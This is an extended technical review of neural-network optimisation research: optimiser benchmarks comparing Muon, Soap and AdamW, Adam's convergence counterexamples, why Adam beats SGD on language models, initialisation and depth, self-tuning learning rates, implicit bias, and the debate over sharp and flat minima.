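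Wen and colleagues ran their searches to remove this problem. They compared ten optimisers with AdamW on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, but tested only a few at the largest size. The training data ranged from one to eight times the Chinchilla recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter. To measure an optimiser's speed-up, they estimated how many tokens AdamW would need to reach the same final loss, and divided that by the number the optimiser had used.

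| Optimiser | Claimed speed-up over AdamW | Speed-up over well-tuned AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2× | None of significance below 0.5 billion parameters |
| Mars | 2× | Below 1.2× on average |
| Cautious AdamW | 2× | Below 1.2× on average |
| Soap | 1.4× | About 1.3× for small models, 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters |
| Muon | 2× | About 1.3× for small models, 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters |

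The most accurate claim came from Soap, whose developers had tuned AdamW separately. A common mistake in other comparisons was to give both optimisers the same settings. The best weight decay is about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so a shared value puts one at a disadvantage. Comparing optimisers before their runs finish is also unreliable, because their ranking can change as the learning rate falls. Sophia's original code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than usual.

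Optimisers that treat each gradient as a matrix, such as Muon and Soap, were consistently the fastest on the smaller models. Muon was best with one to four times the Chinchilla amount of data, but Soap and Kron, another matrix method, overtook it at eight times. At 1.2 billion parameters, the lower loss no longer improved results on standard benchmarks, where AdamW averaged 67.15 per cent and Muon 66.98 per cent.

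*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), another large comparison, tests 11 optimisers on models with up to 720 million parameters and ranks them differently. According to Wen and colleagues, Mars and AdEMAMix beat Muon there mainly because of the batch size. The most thoroughly tuned runs in that comparison used batches of at most 0.1 million tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million. Mars and AdEMAMix reduce gradient noise, which helps more when batches are small.

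The effect of model size is also in dispute. Wen and colleagues extrapolated from 16 runs that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the Chinchilla amount of data. DeepSeek and Moonshot chose Muon for much larger models, but those runs are not controlled comparisons.

Qiu and colleagues suspected that the speed-up shrinks because engineers scale the settings badly. They scaled the learning rate by μP and made the weight decay proportional to 1/width. Muon, Soap and Shampoo, an older matrix method, then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Without this scaling, the advantage soon disappeared, so the theory of scaling clearly affected what the experiment found. Bad scaling is a plausible explanation for the earlier result, because Wen and colleagues had checked their predicted settings at 1.2 billion parameters only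 for AdamW. But the two studies used different data, so the question is not settled.

### One configuration for nine tasks

The AlgoPerf benchmark makes tuning part of the test. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports on a version in which each entry must use the same configuration, except for batch size, on nine tasks, including translation, speech recognition and the reconstruction of medical scans. The score depends on how quickly the entry reaches a set result on fixed hardware.

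Schedule-Free AdamW, which replaces learning-rate decay with averaging, came first of 13 entries but reached the target on only six of the nine tasks. Muon came sixth but would have come first if the targets had been 12 per cent easier. A second Muon entry did much worse, mostly because of its hyperparameters.

The runner-up was nominally AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower running average of gradients to AdamW. This entry phased in the slow average over 500,000 steps, but the tasks last only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the average never had much effect and the entry was in practice a well-tuned AdamW. Another entry that did use the slow average came twelfth. A reader who saw only the ranking would have credited a mechanism that was barely active, which is the kind of error Rahimi and Recht wanted better experiments to catch.

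Kasimbeg and colleagues also tried 100 configurations of each of four optimisers. NAdamW is AdamW with Nesterov momentum, and DiLoCo adds a second momentum step after each series of AdamW steps. Each score is the time allowed divided by the time needed, averaged over the nine tasks, so higher is better.

| Optimiser | Best single configuration | Best configuration for each task |
|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.99 | 1.51 |
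| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| DiLoCo | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| AdEMAMix | 0.58 | 1.40 |

The best optimiser depends on how much tuning a team can do. Muon is the fastest if the team can tune it for each task, and NAdamW is slightly better if one configuration must be used for all tasks. If the team can try only five configurations or fewer, DiLoCo is best, because only 1 per cent of its configurations did very badly, compared with 70 per cent or more for the other optimisers.

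The learning rate was among the two most important settings in almost every case, and for some pairs of tasks the ranges of good learning rates did not overlap. Sensitivity to the learning rate also varies between optimisers. In *Evolution of Optimization Methods* (2026), the Adam family was very sensitive on an image transformer, while some other optimisers kept accuracy above 60 per cent from a tenth to ten times the base rate.

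### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues accept LeCun's account of history and use two of the same examples, the steam engine and the aeroplane. They argue that theory is now starting to catch up. The theory they expect, which they call *learning mechanics*, would predict measurable quantities such as the loss and the sharpness for typical networks. This is a different aim from that of the hardness theorems, which concern the worst possible training set. They give five lines of evidence:

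- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, such as networks without activations.
- Networks become easier to describe as their width or depth goes to infinity.
- Simple empirical laws, such as scaling laws and the edge of stability, describe important features of training.
- Theorists can separate the effects of some hyperparameters, as μP does for width and learning rate.
- Different networks often behave alike. For example, image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

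The two-weight network shows what an exact solution can offer. Let the right answer be s instead of 1, so that the loss is ½(ab − s)², and start with a = b. With very small steps, the product c = ab follows

dc/dt = 2c(s − c),

where time is the sum of the learning rates so far. The product grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at s. From c = 0.001, it gets halfway to s = 4 at time 1.0, but takes until 3.5 to get halfway to s = 1. With a suitable starting point, a larger network without activations learns each pattern in the data by a separate equation of this kind, so it learns the strongest patterns first. Simon and colleagues note that ordinary networks also tend to learn simpler functions before complex ones.

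The five lines of evidence vary in strength. μP began as a calculation, and experiments then confirmed much of what it predicted. Scaling laws and the edge of stability began as measurements. Their regularity suggests that a simple explanation exists, but nobody has found one for the exponents of the scaling laws.

Some sceptics object that decades of work have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues reply that the most informative networks are recent, that experiments are now quick, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Others object that the networks theorists can solve are primitive next to a language model. Simon and colleagues agree that a full theory of language models is a long way off, but point out that partial theories already help engineers scale hyperparameters and design optimisers. They tell those who would prefer a theory of data that both are necessary.

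Another objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. The reply is that human experts are more likely to make the breakthroughs, with the help of AI, and that people need a theory they can follow in order to oversee AI systems. This reply depends on a forecast. The reply about partial theories is the most convincing, because engineers already use μP.

They admit that, for now, "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". Their open problems include why Adam and Muon train language models better than SGD does, and whether theory can eliminate hyperparameters. Until someone solves the first, engineers will have to choose optimisers by comparisons like those above.

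### The order of method and theory

Practitioners were right to ignore a theorem showing that Adam can fail. Kingma and Ba published the method in 2014 with a convergence proof for convex losses. In 2018, as Zhang recounts, Reddi and colleagues found a convex problem on which Adam fails. The problem has a single weight between −1 and 1. One batch gives a gradient of n, and each of the other n − 1 batches gives −1. The average gradient is positive, so the minimum is at −1. But Adam divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, which is largest when the large gradient arrives. This shrinks the one step in the right direction, and the many small steps in the other direction push the weight to 1. For any of the usual settings of Adam's two running averages, a large enough n causes this failure.

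Engineers kept using Adam with those settings, and in 2022 Zhang and others explained why they could. The counterexample depends on choosing the problem after Adam's settings are fixed, but engineers choose the settings for a problem they already have. The convergence proof by Zhang and others covers the engineers' case.

Qiu and colleagues trace Muon, by contrast, to a result by Bernstein and Newhouse, who showed that Shampoo without its running averages reduces to the update UVᵀ. Muon's developers then found a fast way to approximate that update.

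| Method | What came first | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | The method, with a proof for convex losses (2014) | A convex counterexample (2018) and a convergence proof for non-convex losses (2022) |
| Warmup | Practice | Explanations based on long early gradients and on falling sharpness |
| Cooldown | Practice, although theory had long called for shrinking steps | A last-iterate bound that favours linear decay (2023) |
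| μP | Theory (2021) | Tests on large language models (2022) and a proof of transfer for networks without activations (2025) |
| Muon | Theory of the update UVᵀ | The optimiser, with several constants found by trial (2024), and convergence proofs (2025) |

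## Whether non-convexity is the reason for the tuning

If non-convexity is the reason for the trial and error, most of the tuning should disappear when the loss is convex. Convex problems are therefore a good test of Ergen and Pilanci's claim. Some heuristics, such as careful initialisation, do become unnecessary there, but others remain, including the choice of learning rate, schedule and optimiser.

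### The learning rate in convex problems

For T steps of SGD on a convex loss, the best constant learning rate is D/(G√T), where D is the distance from the starting point to a minimum and G is the limit on the length of the gradients. Nobody knows D or G before the run. A rate ten times too high or too low makes the bound on the average excess loss about five times as large, and the run then needs about 25 times as many steps to reach the same bound.

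On small convex problems, engineers can avoid this tuning. Ergen and Pilanci used a general-purpose convex solver, which sets its steps automatically, for their heartbeat recordings and small public datasets. For the image collections, they ran SGD, Adagrad or Adam on the convex program in batches of 1,000 and chose the learning rates by grid search. (Adagrad divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of that weight's past squared gradients.) They also replaced the program's constraints with a penalty of strength 0.01, so they still had to choose a learning rate, a batch size and a penalty strength for the convex program.

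Ergen and Pilanci write that initialisation, batch size and schedule "have no effect on the final model" when the problem is convex. This holds only if the problem has a unique solution and the training run reaches it, which a run with noisy batches or a limited budget may not do.

### Adam on a convex problem

Another of Adam's settings, β₂, matters even when the loss is convex. Adam updates its running average of squared gradients by v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g², so β₂ determines how long a large gradient g affects the average. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2018) also gives a shorter version of the counterexample from the previous section. It has a single weight x, again between −1 and 1, whose gradients repeat in the cycle C, −1, −1. For any C greater than 2, the minimum is at x = −1.

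With C = 3, β₂ = 0.1 and no averaging of the gradients themselves, v settles into a cycle of about 8.2, 1.7 and 1.1 after the three gradients. Adam divides each gradient by √v, so at learning rate η it moves the weight by −1.05η, +0.76η and +0.97η. The weight drifts 0.68η in the wrong direction every cycle and ends at x = 1, the worst point in the range. SGD moves the weight by −3η, +η and +η, so it ends at the minimum.

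A longer memory solves this example. With β₂ = 0.999, v stays close to 3.7, so Adam shrinks all three gradients by nearly the same factor and moves the right way. But *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) proved that, whatever β₁ and β₂ are, Adam fails on the same cycle if C is close enough to 2, and so do AdamW and Muon. The failure can be tiny, though. With the common values β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, Adam fails only if C is between 2 and about 2.00005, and the average loss at the wrong end is then less than 0.00004 above the minimum.

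Reddi and colleagues proposed a variant, AMSGrad, which divides by the root of the largest v so far, so that a large gradient never loses its influence. Their convergence proof for AMSGrad was also flawed, and Phuong and Phong (2019) repaired it in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*. Heilman and Mohanty observe that Adam still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad.

Zhang's convergence theorem for Adam requires a β₂ closer to 1 when the dataset is split into more batches. It gives no usable value, because the allowed gap between β₂ and 1 shrinks as 1/n⁵ and is on the order of 10⁻¹⁵ for n = 1,000 batches. But experiments support the advice that smaller batches need a larger β₂. Zhang cites a rule of thumb from Marek and colleagues, which replaces β₂ with β₂^(B₂/B₁) when the batch size changes from B₁ to B₂. Cutting the batch size to a tenth, for example, raises β₂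 from 0.95 to about 0.995. The right β₂ therefore depends on gradient noise, with or without convexity.

### Why Adam beats SGD on language models

SGD usually trains language models much more slowly than Adam. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) reproduces this gap in a convex problem. The model computes a linear score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. The training set has 22,528 examples. One class has 2,048 of them, two classes have 1,024 each, four have 512 each, and so on down to classes with two each. The inputs are random numbers unrelated to the classes, but each example has enough of them for the model to fit the whole training set.

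Kunstner and colleagues trained this model on full batches, with the best constant learning rate for each optimiser. Adam made progress on all the classes, while gradient descent made much less on the rare ones. In a smaller version, gradient descent needed about 1,000 steps to bring the loss on the rarest classes below its starting value. This gap can't come from non-convexity or batch noise.

They explain the mechanism with a weighted sum of parabolas,

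L(w) = Σₖ πₖ · ½wₖ²,

where πₖ is the frequency of class k. Gradient descent multiplies wₖ by 1 − ηπₖ at each step. With η = 1/π₁, the weight of the most common class reaches its minimum in one step, but the weight of a class 1,000 times rarer takes about 693 steps to halve. A learning rate above 2/π₁ would make the common class diverge. If every weight instead moves by the same amount against the sign of its gradient, which is roughly what Adam does, the frequencies don't matter.

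Rare classes matter in language because together they make up much of the text. When Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with SGD, the loss on the rarest tenth of the data was still above its starting value after 15,000 steps. They also created the problem in an image classifier by combining ordinary handwritten digits, with about 5,000 images per class, with 10,240 new classes of five images each, marked by a barcode in the corner. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes. When they used it to train on the new classes alone, so that all were equally rare, the error became negligible within 200 steps.

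Zhang gives a related explanation based on the Hessian. In a trained network, the large entries of the Hessian lie mostly in square blocks along the diagonal. Most blocks correspond to the weights of one neuron, though in some attention matrices each block corresponds to one attention head. In transformers, the eigenvalues differ greatly from block to block, while in convolutional networks the blocks are more alike. Zhang found that SGD matched Adam on problems where the blocks were similar and did worse than Adam where they differed.

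Suppose one block has curvatures 1 and 2, and another has 1,000 and 2,000. Gradient descent with the best single learning rate reduces the slowest error by about 0.1 per cent per step, so shrinking that error by a factor of 1,000 takes about 6,900 steps. With a separate rate for each block, seven steps are enough. Zhang proved a version of this result for a simplified Adam on quadratic losses. In simulations where the whole Hessian had a condition number of 5,000 (the ratio of its largest to smallest eigenvalue), the theorem implied that Adam would be about five times as fast as gradient descent in at least two thirds of the trials.

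Adam-mini, an optimiser based on this idea, provides more direct evidence. It replaces at least 99.9 per cent of the entries in Adam's v with one average per block, and Zhang reports that it performs at least as well as Adam. The differences between blocks therefore seem to matter more than those between individual weights. The large models DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3 also apply Muon separately to each attention head, as Zhang recommends.

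The losses in Zhang's theorem are convex, so this explanation is about conditioning, or how unevenly the loss curves in different directions. Non-convexity may still contribute indirectly. Zhang traces the blocks to the multiplication of large matrices, which also makes the loss non-convex. The differences between blocks come partly from rare words and the softmax in attention. On random quadratics without blocks, Adam did worse than gradient descent, because scaling each weight separately cannot correct uneven curvature along directions that combine many weights.

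Neither explanation covers every case. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate and momentum of both optimisers on text, images, graphs and DNA. Adam kept its advantage on human DNA, which has a vocabulary of five tokens with nearly equal frequencies. But a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, which has 19,167 classes of very unequal size, could do better with SGD. Replacing attention with convolutions in a language model did not close the gap. SGD's final loss was about 8 per cent higher than Adam's with attention and 10 per cent higher without it.

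Batch size had the most consistent effect. For a fixed number of training examples, SGD did relatively better with small batches and Adam with large ones. The batch size at which Adam overtook SGD varied with the data and the architecture, and was much larger for images. Saying that transformers need Adam is therefore an overstatement. The batch-size effect also fits Kunstner and colleagues' result, because a full batch is the largest possible one. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues reproduce the crossover with a model based on gradient noise and the smoothness of the loss in two norms, so the pattern does not depend on bad minima or saddles.

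### What depth adds

The best evidence for Ergen and Pilanci's claim comes from the heuristics that deal with depth. Consider a network with n ReLU neurons in each layer and random starting weights with mean zero and variance σ². Each neuron adds up n products, so the mean square of its sum is nσ² times that of the layer's inputs. The ReLU then removes the negative half of the sums, which halves the mean square. Each layer therefore multiplies the mean square of the signal by

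nσ²/2.

With σ² = 1/n, each layer halves the signal's mean square, so after 50 layers the mean square is 2⁻⁵⁰ of its original value and a typical signal is about 3×10⁻⁸ of its original size. With σ² = 4/n, each layer doubles the mean square, and a typical signal grows about 34 million times over the same 50 layers. Only σ² = 2/n keeps the size constant. The gradient passes back through the same matrices, so it vanishes or explodes in the same way.

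Normalisation prevents this by resetting the size of the signal at each layer, and residual connections limit how much it changes. If each block's output is unrelated to its input and equal in size, and the network divides the output by √50 before adding it to the input, each block multiplies the signal's mean square by 1 + 1/50. Fifty blocks together multiply it by only about 2.7.

A vanishing gradient can be a direct sign of non-convexity. Take a chain of 50 single weights with the loss

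½(w₁w₂…w₅₀ − 1)²,

and start every weight at 0.7. The product is about 2×10⁻⁸, so the loss is almost exactly ½, while the gradient has a length of only 1.8×10⁻⁷. There is a minimum at a distance of 2.1, where every weight is 1. For a convex function, the excess loss could be no more than the gradient's length times this distance, or about 4×10⁻⁷. The real excess is over a million times larger, so no convex loss can have such a plateau. Exploding gradients are weaker evidence, because a convex function such as x¹⁰⁰ can be just as steep.

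Initialisation matters for the same reason. Gradient descent on a convex loss can start with all weights at zero, but a deep network that starts there is usually at a saddle and never moves. Extra width also helps with non-convexity when it removes bad minima, as in Safran and Shamir's experiments. But a sampled convex program also requires choosing a similar setting, the number of activation patterns.

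Normalisation has a partial counterpart in convex problems, where engineers often rescale the inputs before fitting a linear model. They need to do this only once, but in a deep network the inputs to each layer change as the earlier layers learn, so the rescaling has to continue throughout training.

Much of this now needs little tuning. The initialisation variance 2/n follows from a short calculation, and engineers usually build normalisation and residual connections into the architecture. The learning rate takes up more of the search, but it would need tuning in a convex problem too. Non-convexity therefore explains why deep networks need some of their safeguards better than it explains the hyperparameter sweeps before each run.

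### Methods that set their own learning rate

If part of the tuning comes from not knowing D and G, an optimiser could estimate them during the run. Adagrad adapts to G through its sum of squared gradients. DoG (*distance over gradients*) does the same, and also replaces D with the greatest distance so far between the weights and their starting point.

D-Adaptation uses convexity to find a lower bound on D. For a convex loss, every full gradient gₜ satisfies gₜ·(wₜ − w*) ≥ 0, where w* is a minimum. Adding this up over the steps and rearranging gives

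D ≥ Σₜ gₜ·(w₁ − wₜ) / ‖Σₜ gₜ‖.

Every term on the right-hand side is known during the run. On the loss |w − 10|, starting from w = 0, the gradient is −1 until the weight reaches 10, so the bound is the weight's average distance from its starting point. The method starts with a tiny estimate of D, usually 10⁻⁶, and raises it as the bound grows.

According to *Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization with a Polyak-type Step size* (2026), D-Adaptation reaches the best possible rate for convex losses with bounded gradients, without knowing D. Prodigy, a later version, comes within logarithmic factors of perfectly tuned SGD. On a non-convex loss, gₜ·(wₜ − w*) can be negative, and the estimate meant to be a lower bound on D can then exceed D. *Revisiting Learning Rate Control* (2025) cautions that the optimality of these methods may not carry over to deep learning, and notes a dispute about how fairly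 their developers tested some of them.

In *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025) tested the main methods on eight tasks from the AlgoPerf benchmark. With the default settings from the original papers, the methods did poorly compared with AdamW and NAdamW, even though those two also had to use the same settings on every task. The researchers then searched for settings of weight decay, momentum and similar quantities that worked well across all the tasks. The best methods improved a lot but still scored slightly below an NAdamW baseline tuned in the same way.

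These methods also leave much of the tuning to the user. D-Adaptation and Prodigy estimate the overall scale of the learning rate, but their developers still recommend a schedule with warmup or decay, which usually requires choosing the length of the run in advance. Prodigy easily diverges with warmup unless the user turns on an extra safeguard. Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues argue that the real difficulty is how much the best settings vary between tasks. If settings found on one small problem worked everywhere, an algorithm with many hyperparameters would be as convenient as one with none.

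Schedule-free training removes a different setting, the decay of the learning rate, and replaces it with averaging, which the basic bound for SGD supports. Schedule-Free AdamW came first in the AlgoPerf comparison from the previous section, but it still needs a learning rate.

Methods derived from convex theory come close to a strong baseline on real networks, which is encouraging for the theory. But these results don't show how much of the remaining tuning comes from non-convexity, because the schedule, momentum and weight decay also matter in convex problems.

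### The likely source of each heuristic

The linearised networks of tangent-kernel theory could help decide the doubtful cases, because their loss is convex but their data, batches and initial gradients are the same as the real network's. An engineer could tune a network and its linearised version with and without a heuristic. If the heuristic helped only the real network, the likely reason would be non-convexity, or at least the way the curvature changes during training. The engineer should compare how much the heuristic improves each version, not their final losses, because linearised networks learn less.

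| Heuristic | Likely source | Evidence, or an experiment that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Scale and noise | The best rate depends on D and G in convex problems too |
| Cooldown | Noise | The convex last-iterate bound also favours it |
| Batch size | Noise | Larger batches cost more and are less noisy for any loss |
| Adam's β₂ | Noise | A value that is too small fails on a convex problem |
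| Momentum | Conditioning | Acceleration also helps on smooth convex losses |
| Weight decay | Scale, and the need to predict new data | Convex models also need a penalty on large weights |
| Adam instead of SGD | Conditioning, with an effect of noise | Compare both on a linearised transformer at several batch sizes |
| Warmup | Doubtful: changing curvature or scale | With squared error, a linearised network has constant curvature. If warmup helps there too, falling sharpness is not the only reason |
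| Clipping | Doubtful: noise or non-convexity | Compare full and small batches on the real and linearised networks |
| Initialisation | Non-convexity | Starting at zero works for convex losses but not for deep networks |
| Normalisation and residual connections | Non-convexity, perhaps also conditioning | Linearise networks with and without them. If the linearised versions gain as much, the source is conditioning |
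| Extra width | Non-convexity | It removes bad minima in small networks |

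## Whether it matters which minimum training reaches

A heuristic can be useful even if it doesn't lower the training loss. Convex reformulation aims at the global minimum of that loss, but a network with more weights than examples usually has many sets of weights that fit the data perfectly. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) point out in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* that minima with similar training losses can differ greatly in how well the network predicts new data. On this view, the learning rate, batch size and optimiser are useful partly because they lead to minima where the network predicts well, and an exact solver might lose that benefit.

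Most networks that fit the training data would predict badly on new data, yet gradient descent usually finds one that predicts well, even without a penalty on the weights (Vardi, 2022, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*). An algorithm's tendency to reach particular solutions that the loss alone does not single out is called its *implicit bias*.

### A regression with many solutions

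Suppose a linear model has two weights and one training example, with input (1, 2) and answer 5. Every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits the example perfectly, including (5, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 2.5). These three solutions give different predictions for new data, such as 5, 1 and 0 for the input (1, 0).

With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) times the vector (1, 2). Gradient descent from zero therefore moves only along that vector and reaches the line of solutions at the point (1, 2), which has the smallest norm of any solution, √5. From (3, 0) it would end at (3.4, 0.8), the solution nearest to that starting point.

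The argument is the same for any number of examples. Each gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so if gradient descent starts from zero, the solution w it reaches is also such a sum. Any other solution is w + z, where z is nonzero and perpendicular to every training input, and therefore to w. The squared norm of w + z is ‖w‖² + ‖z‖², which is larger than ‖w‖².

The optimiser also affects which solution training reaches. If both weights move by the same amount at each step, as in Adam without its running averages, training from zero ends at (5/3, 5/3), the solution whose largest entry is smallest. This loss is convex, so non-convexity plays no part in which solution training reaches.

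### Margins in classification

In classification, the usual loss has no minimum if the model can classify every training example correctly. Larger weights make the model more confident and lower the loss, but the loss never reaches zero. The direction in which the weights grow is then what matters.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that for a linear model this direction approaches the one with the largest *margin*, the distance from the boundary between the classes to the nearest example. The penalty on a correctly classified example shrinks exponentially as its score grows, so the examples nearest the boundary soon dominate the gradient. If two examples have input vectors of the same length, one with a score of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much to the gradient as one with a score of 20.

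Convergence is slow because the distance to the best direction shrinks as 1/log T after T steps. Halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why continuing to train can help after the model stops making errors on the training data.

The results for networks are weaker. Vardi's survey covers these cases:

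- In a fully connected network without activations, gradient descent with very small steps approaches the same maximum-margin direction as a linear model, provided that the loss goes to zero.
- If the weight matrices are diagonal, the margin uses a different measure of size, which favours solutions with few non-zero entries. But if training starts with large weights and stops at a fixed loss, ordinary length is the relevant measure again.
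- In a ReLU network without residual connections, and with no biases after the first layer, the direction approaches a stationary point of the margin problem once the loss is low enough.

The margin problem for ReLU networks is to find the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) states the conditions that define the problem's stationary points. A stationary point may not even be a local optimum, so the theorem is weaker than the title implies. Vardi adds that the implicit bias of networks with residual connections is not well understood.

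*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) shows that the optimiser determines which margin training tends to increase. The margins differ in how they measure the size of the weights. Adam's uses the largest entry, and Muon's uses the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix. The proof covers two-class problems and smooth networks in which scaling all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. It assumes a decaying learning rate, infinitely small steps, and weights whose direction converges. These conditions are far from those of ordinary training, but the result gives a precise reason to expect different optimisers to produce different networks.

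### Batch size and flat minima

A more popular account is that good minima are flat. If the loss on new data is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss, the shift should raise the loss much less at a flat minimum than at a sharp one.

In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues tested this with six networks. They trained each with Adam, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set, and stopped when the loss no longer improved. To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around the final weights for the highest loss and expressed the rise from the loss at those weights as a percentage of one plus that starting loss. The table gives averages over five runs. TIMIT is a collection of speech recordings.

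| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
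| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

Training accuracy was above 98 per cent in every case, so the large-batch runs had also fit the data. Keskar and colleagues concluded that the noise in small batches pushes the weights out of sharp basins.

However, the experiment changed the batch size rather than the sharpness itself, and a larger batch also means fewer updates per pass through the data. *Train longer, generalize better*, a 2017 reply to Keskar and colleagues, attributes the gap to the small number of updates, and *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that adjusting this number can remove the gap completely. The same survey describes how engineers trained on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images without losing accuracy, after scaling up the learning rate and adding a warmup.

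### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised the more basic problem, in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, that rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights, as in the derivation of the convex program, changes the sharpness of a minimum but not the network's function. For example, the loss ½(ab − 1)² has minima at (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Both give f(x) = x, but the sharpness is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second. Dinh and colleagues proved that for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has equivalent minima, computing the same function, that are arbitrarily sharp.

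Sharpness alone therefore can't determine how well a network predicts, but it could still be a useful guide among the minima that training finds. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) defends it on these grounds, citing a large comparison by Jiang and others in which measures of sharpness best predicted test performance among more than 40 candidates.

*Adaptive* sharpness avoids the objection by changing each weight in proportion to its size. If both weights of the small network grow by 1 per cent, their product grows by 2.01 per cent at either minimum, so the loss rises equally. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested this measure on larger models:

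- For 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8 to 37.2 per cent, the correlation between sharpness and test error was near zero or negative.
- They also studied 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and text, 71 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet. The flatter versions did worse on unusual images such as sketches.
- For 50 fine-tuned copies of BERT that differed only in their random seed, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, although the copies' errors on one test ranged from 45 to 95 per cent.

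In another experiment with small image classifiers, sharpness predicted test error among residual networks trained with the same data augmentation, but not across different kinds of augmentation. Sharpness mostly reflected the learning rate, and a high learning rate helps in some settings and hurts in others.

Andriushchenko and colleagues use linear networks with diagonal weight matrices to explain why no single measure works. In these networks, average adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the absolute values of the model's coefficients, which suits data in which few inputs matter. Worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest absolute value, which suits data in which many inputs matter. The regression with two weights is a simpler example, because its Hessian is the same everywhere and all its solutions are therefore equally flat, although they make different predictions.

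### Sharpness-aware minimisation

The best evidence for flatness comes from a method that seeks it directly. Foret and colleagues' sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ of the weights. Each update first moves uphill to

w′ = w + ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖,

computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights w. This takes two gradient computations per step, so Foret and colleagues let the ordinary SGD runs train for up to twice as long. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, SAM still reduced the test error from 18.8 to 16.5 per cent. For PyramidNet, a deeper network, it reduced the error from 19.7 to 14.6 per cent.

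SAM improved these classifiers, but flatness may not be the only reason. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) studied two-layer ReLU networks on a task where each input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. It measured sharpness as the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues.

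| Network | Do all the flattest solutions predict well? | Did SAM's solution predict well? |
|---|---|---|
| Without biases | Yes, with enough examples | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| With simplified batch normalisation | Yes, under a condition on the training set | Yes |
| With simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

When the network has biases, one of the flattest solutions memorises each training example with a separate neuron and gets every other input wrong. The last row is the most informative because SAM found a good solution even though bad ones were equally flat, so something else about the algorithm must have helped. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) proposes judging sharpness by the complexity of the function the network has learned, rather than assuming that flatter is better.

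### The flattest regions

In *Flatland*, presented at the ICML conference, Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) found that the flattest regions can also stop a network from learning. Their line search doubles or halves the size of each full-batch gradient descent step until it is roughly the largest that still guarantees convergence. They trained six kinds of network on 5,000 images from each of four datasets, mostly with squared error.

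If the last layer has a bias for each of the K classes, the sharpness can't fall below 2/K, which is 0.2 for ten classes. The loss averages K squared errors, so its second derivative with respect to each of these biases is always 2/K.

Some runs got stuck at chance accuracy within about 100 steps. In at least one layer, over 95 per cent of the neurons output almost zero. The hidden layers' gradients nearly vanished, and only the last layer's biases were still learning. The Hessian at the points where these runs got stuck had eigenvalues of both signs, so the points were saddles.

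Sharpness tends to settle near 2/η, so Galli and colleagues kept the learning rate η below K, which lets the sharpness stay slightly above 2/K. This limit turned failed runs into successful ones, often with better test accuracy than a rival method for choosing large steps achieved. The researchers want larger experiments to confirm the accuracy results.

The finding refutes the rule that flatter is always better. But it has little bearing on the choice between minima that fit the data equally well, because the failed runs never fitted the data. *When Flatter Is Not Always Better* (2026), from MCML, the institute with which several of the researchers are affiliated, likewise cautions that the result does not make flatness unimportant.

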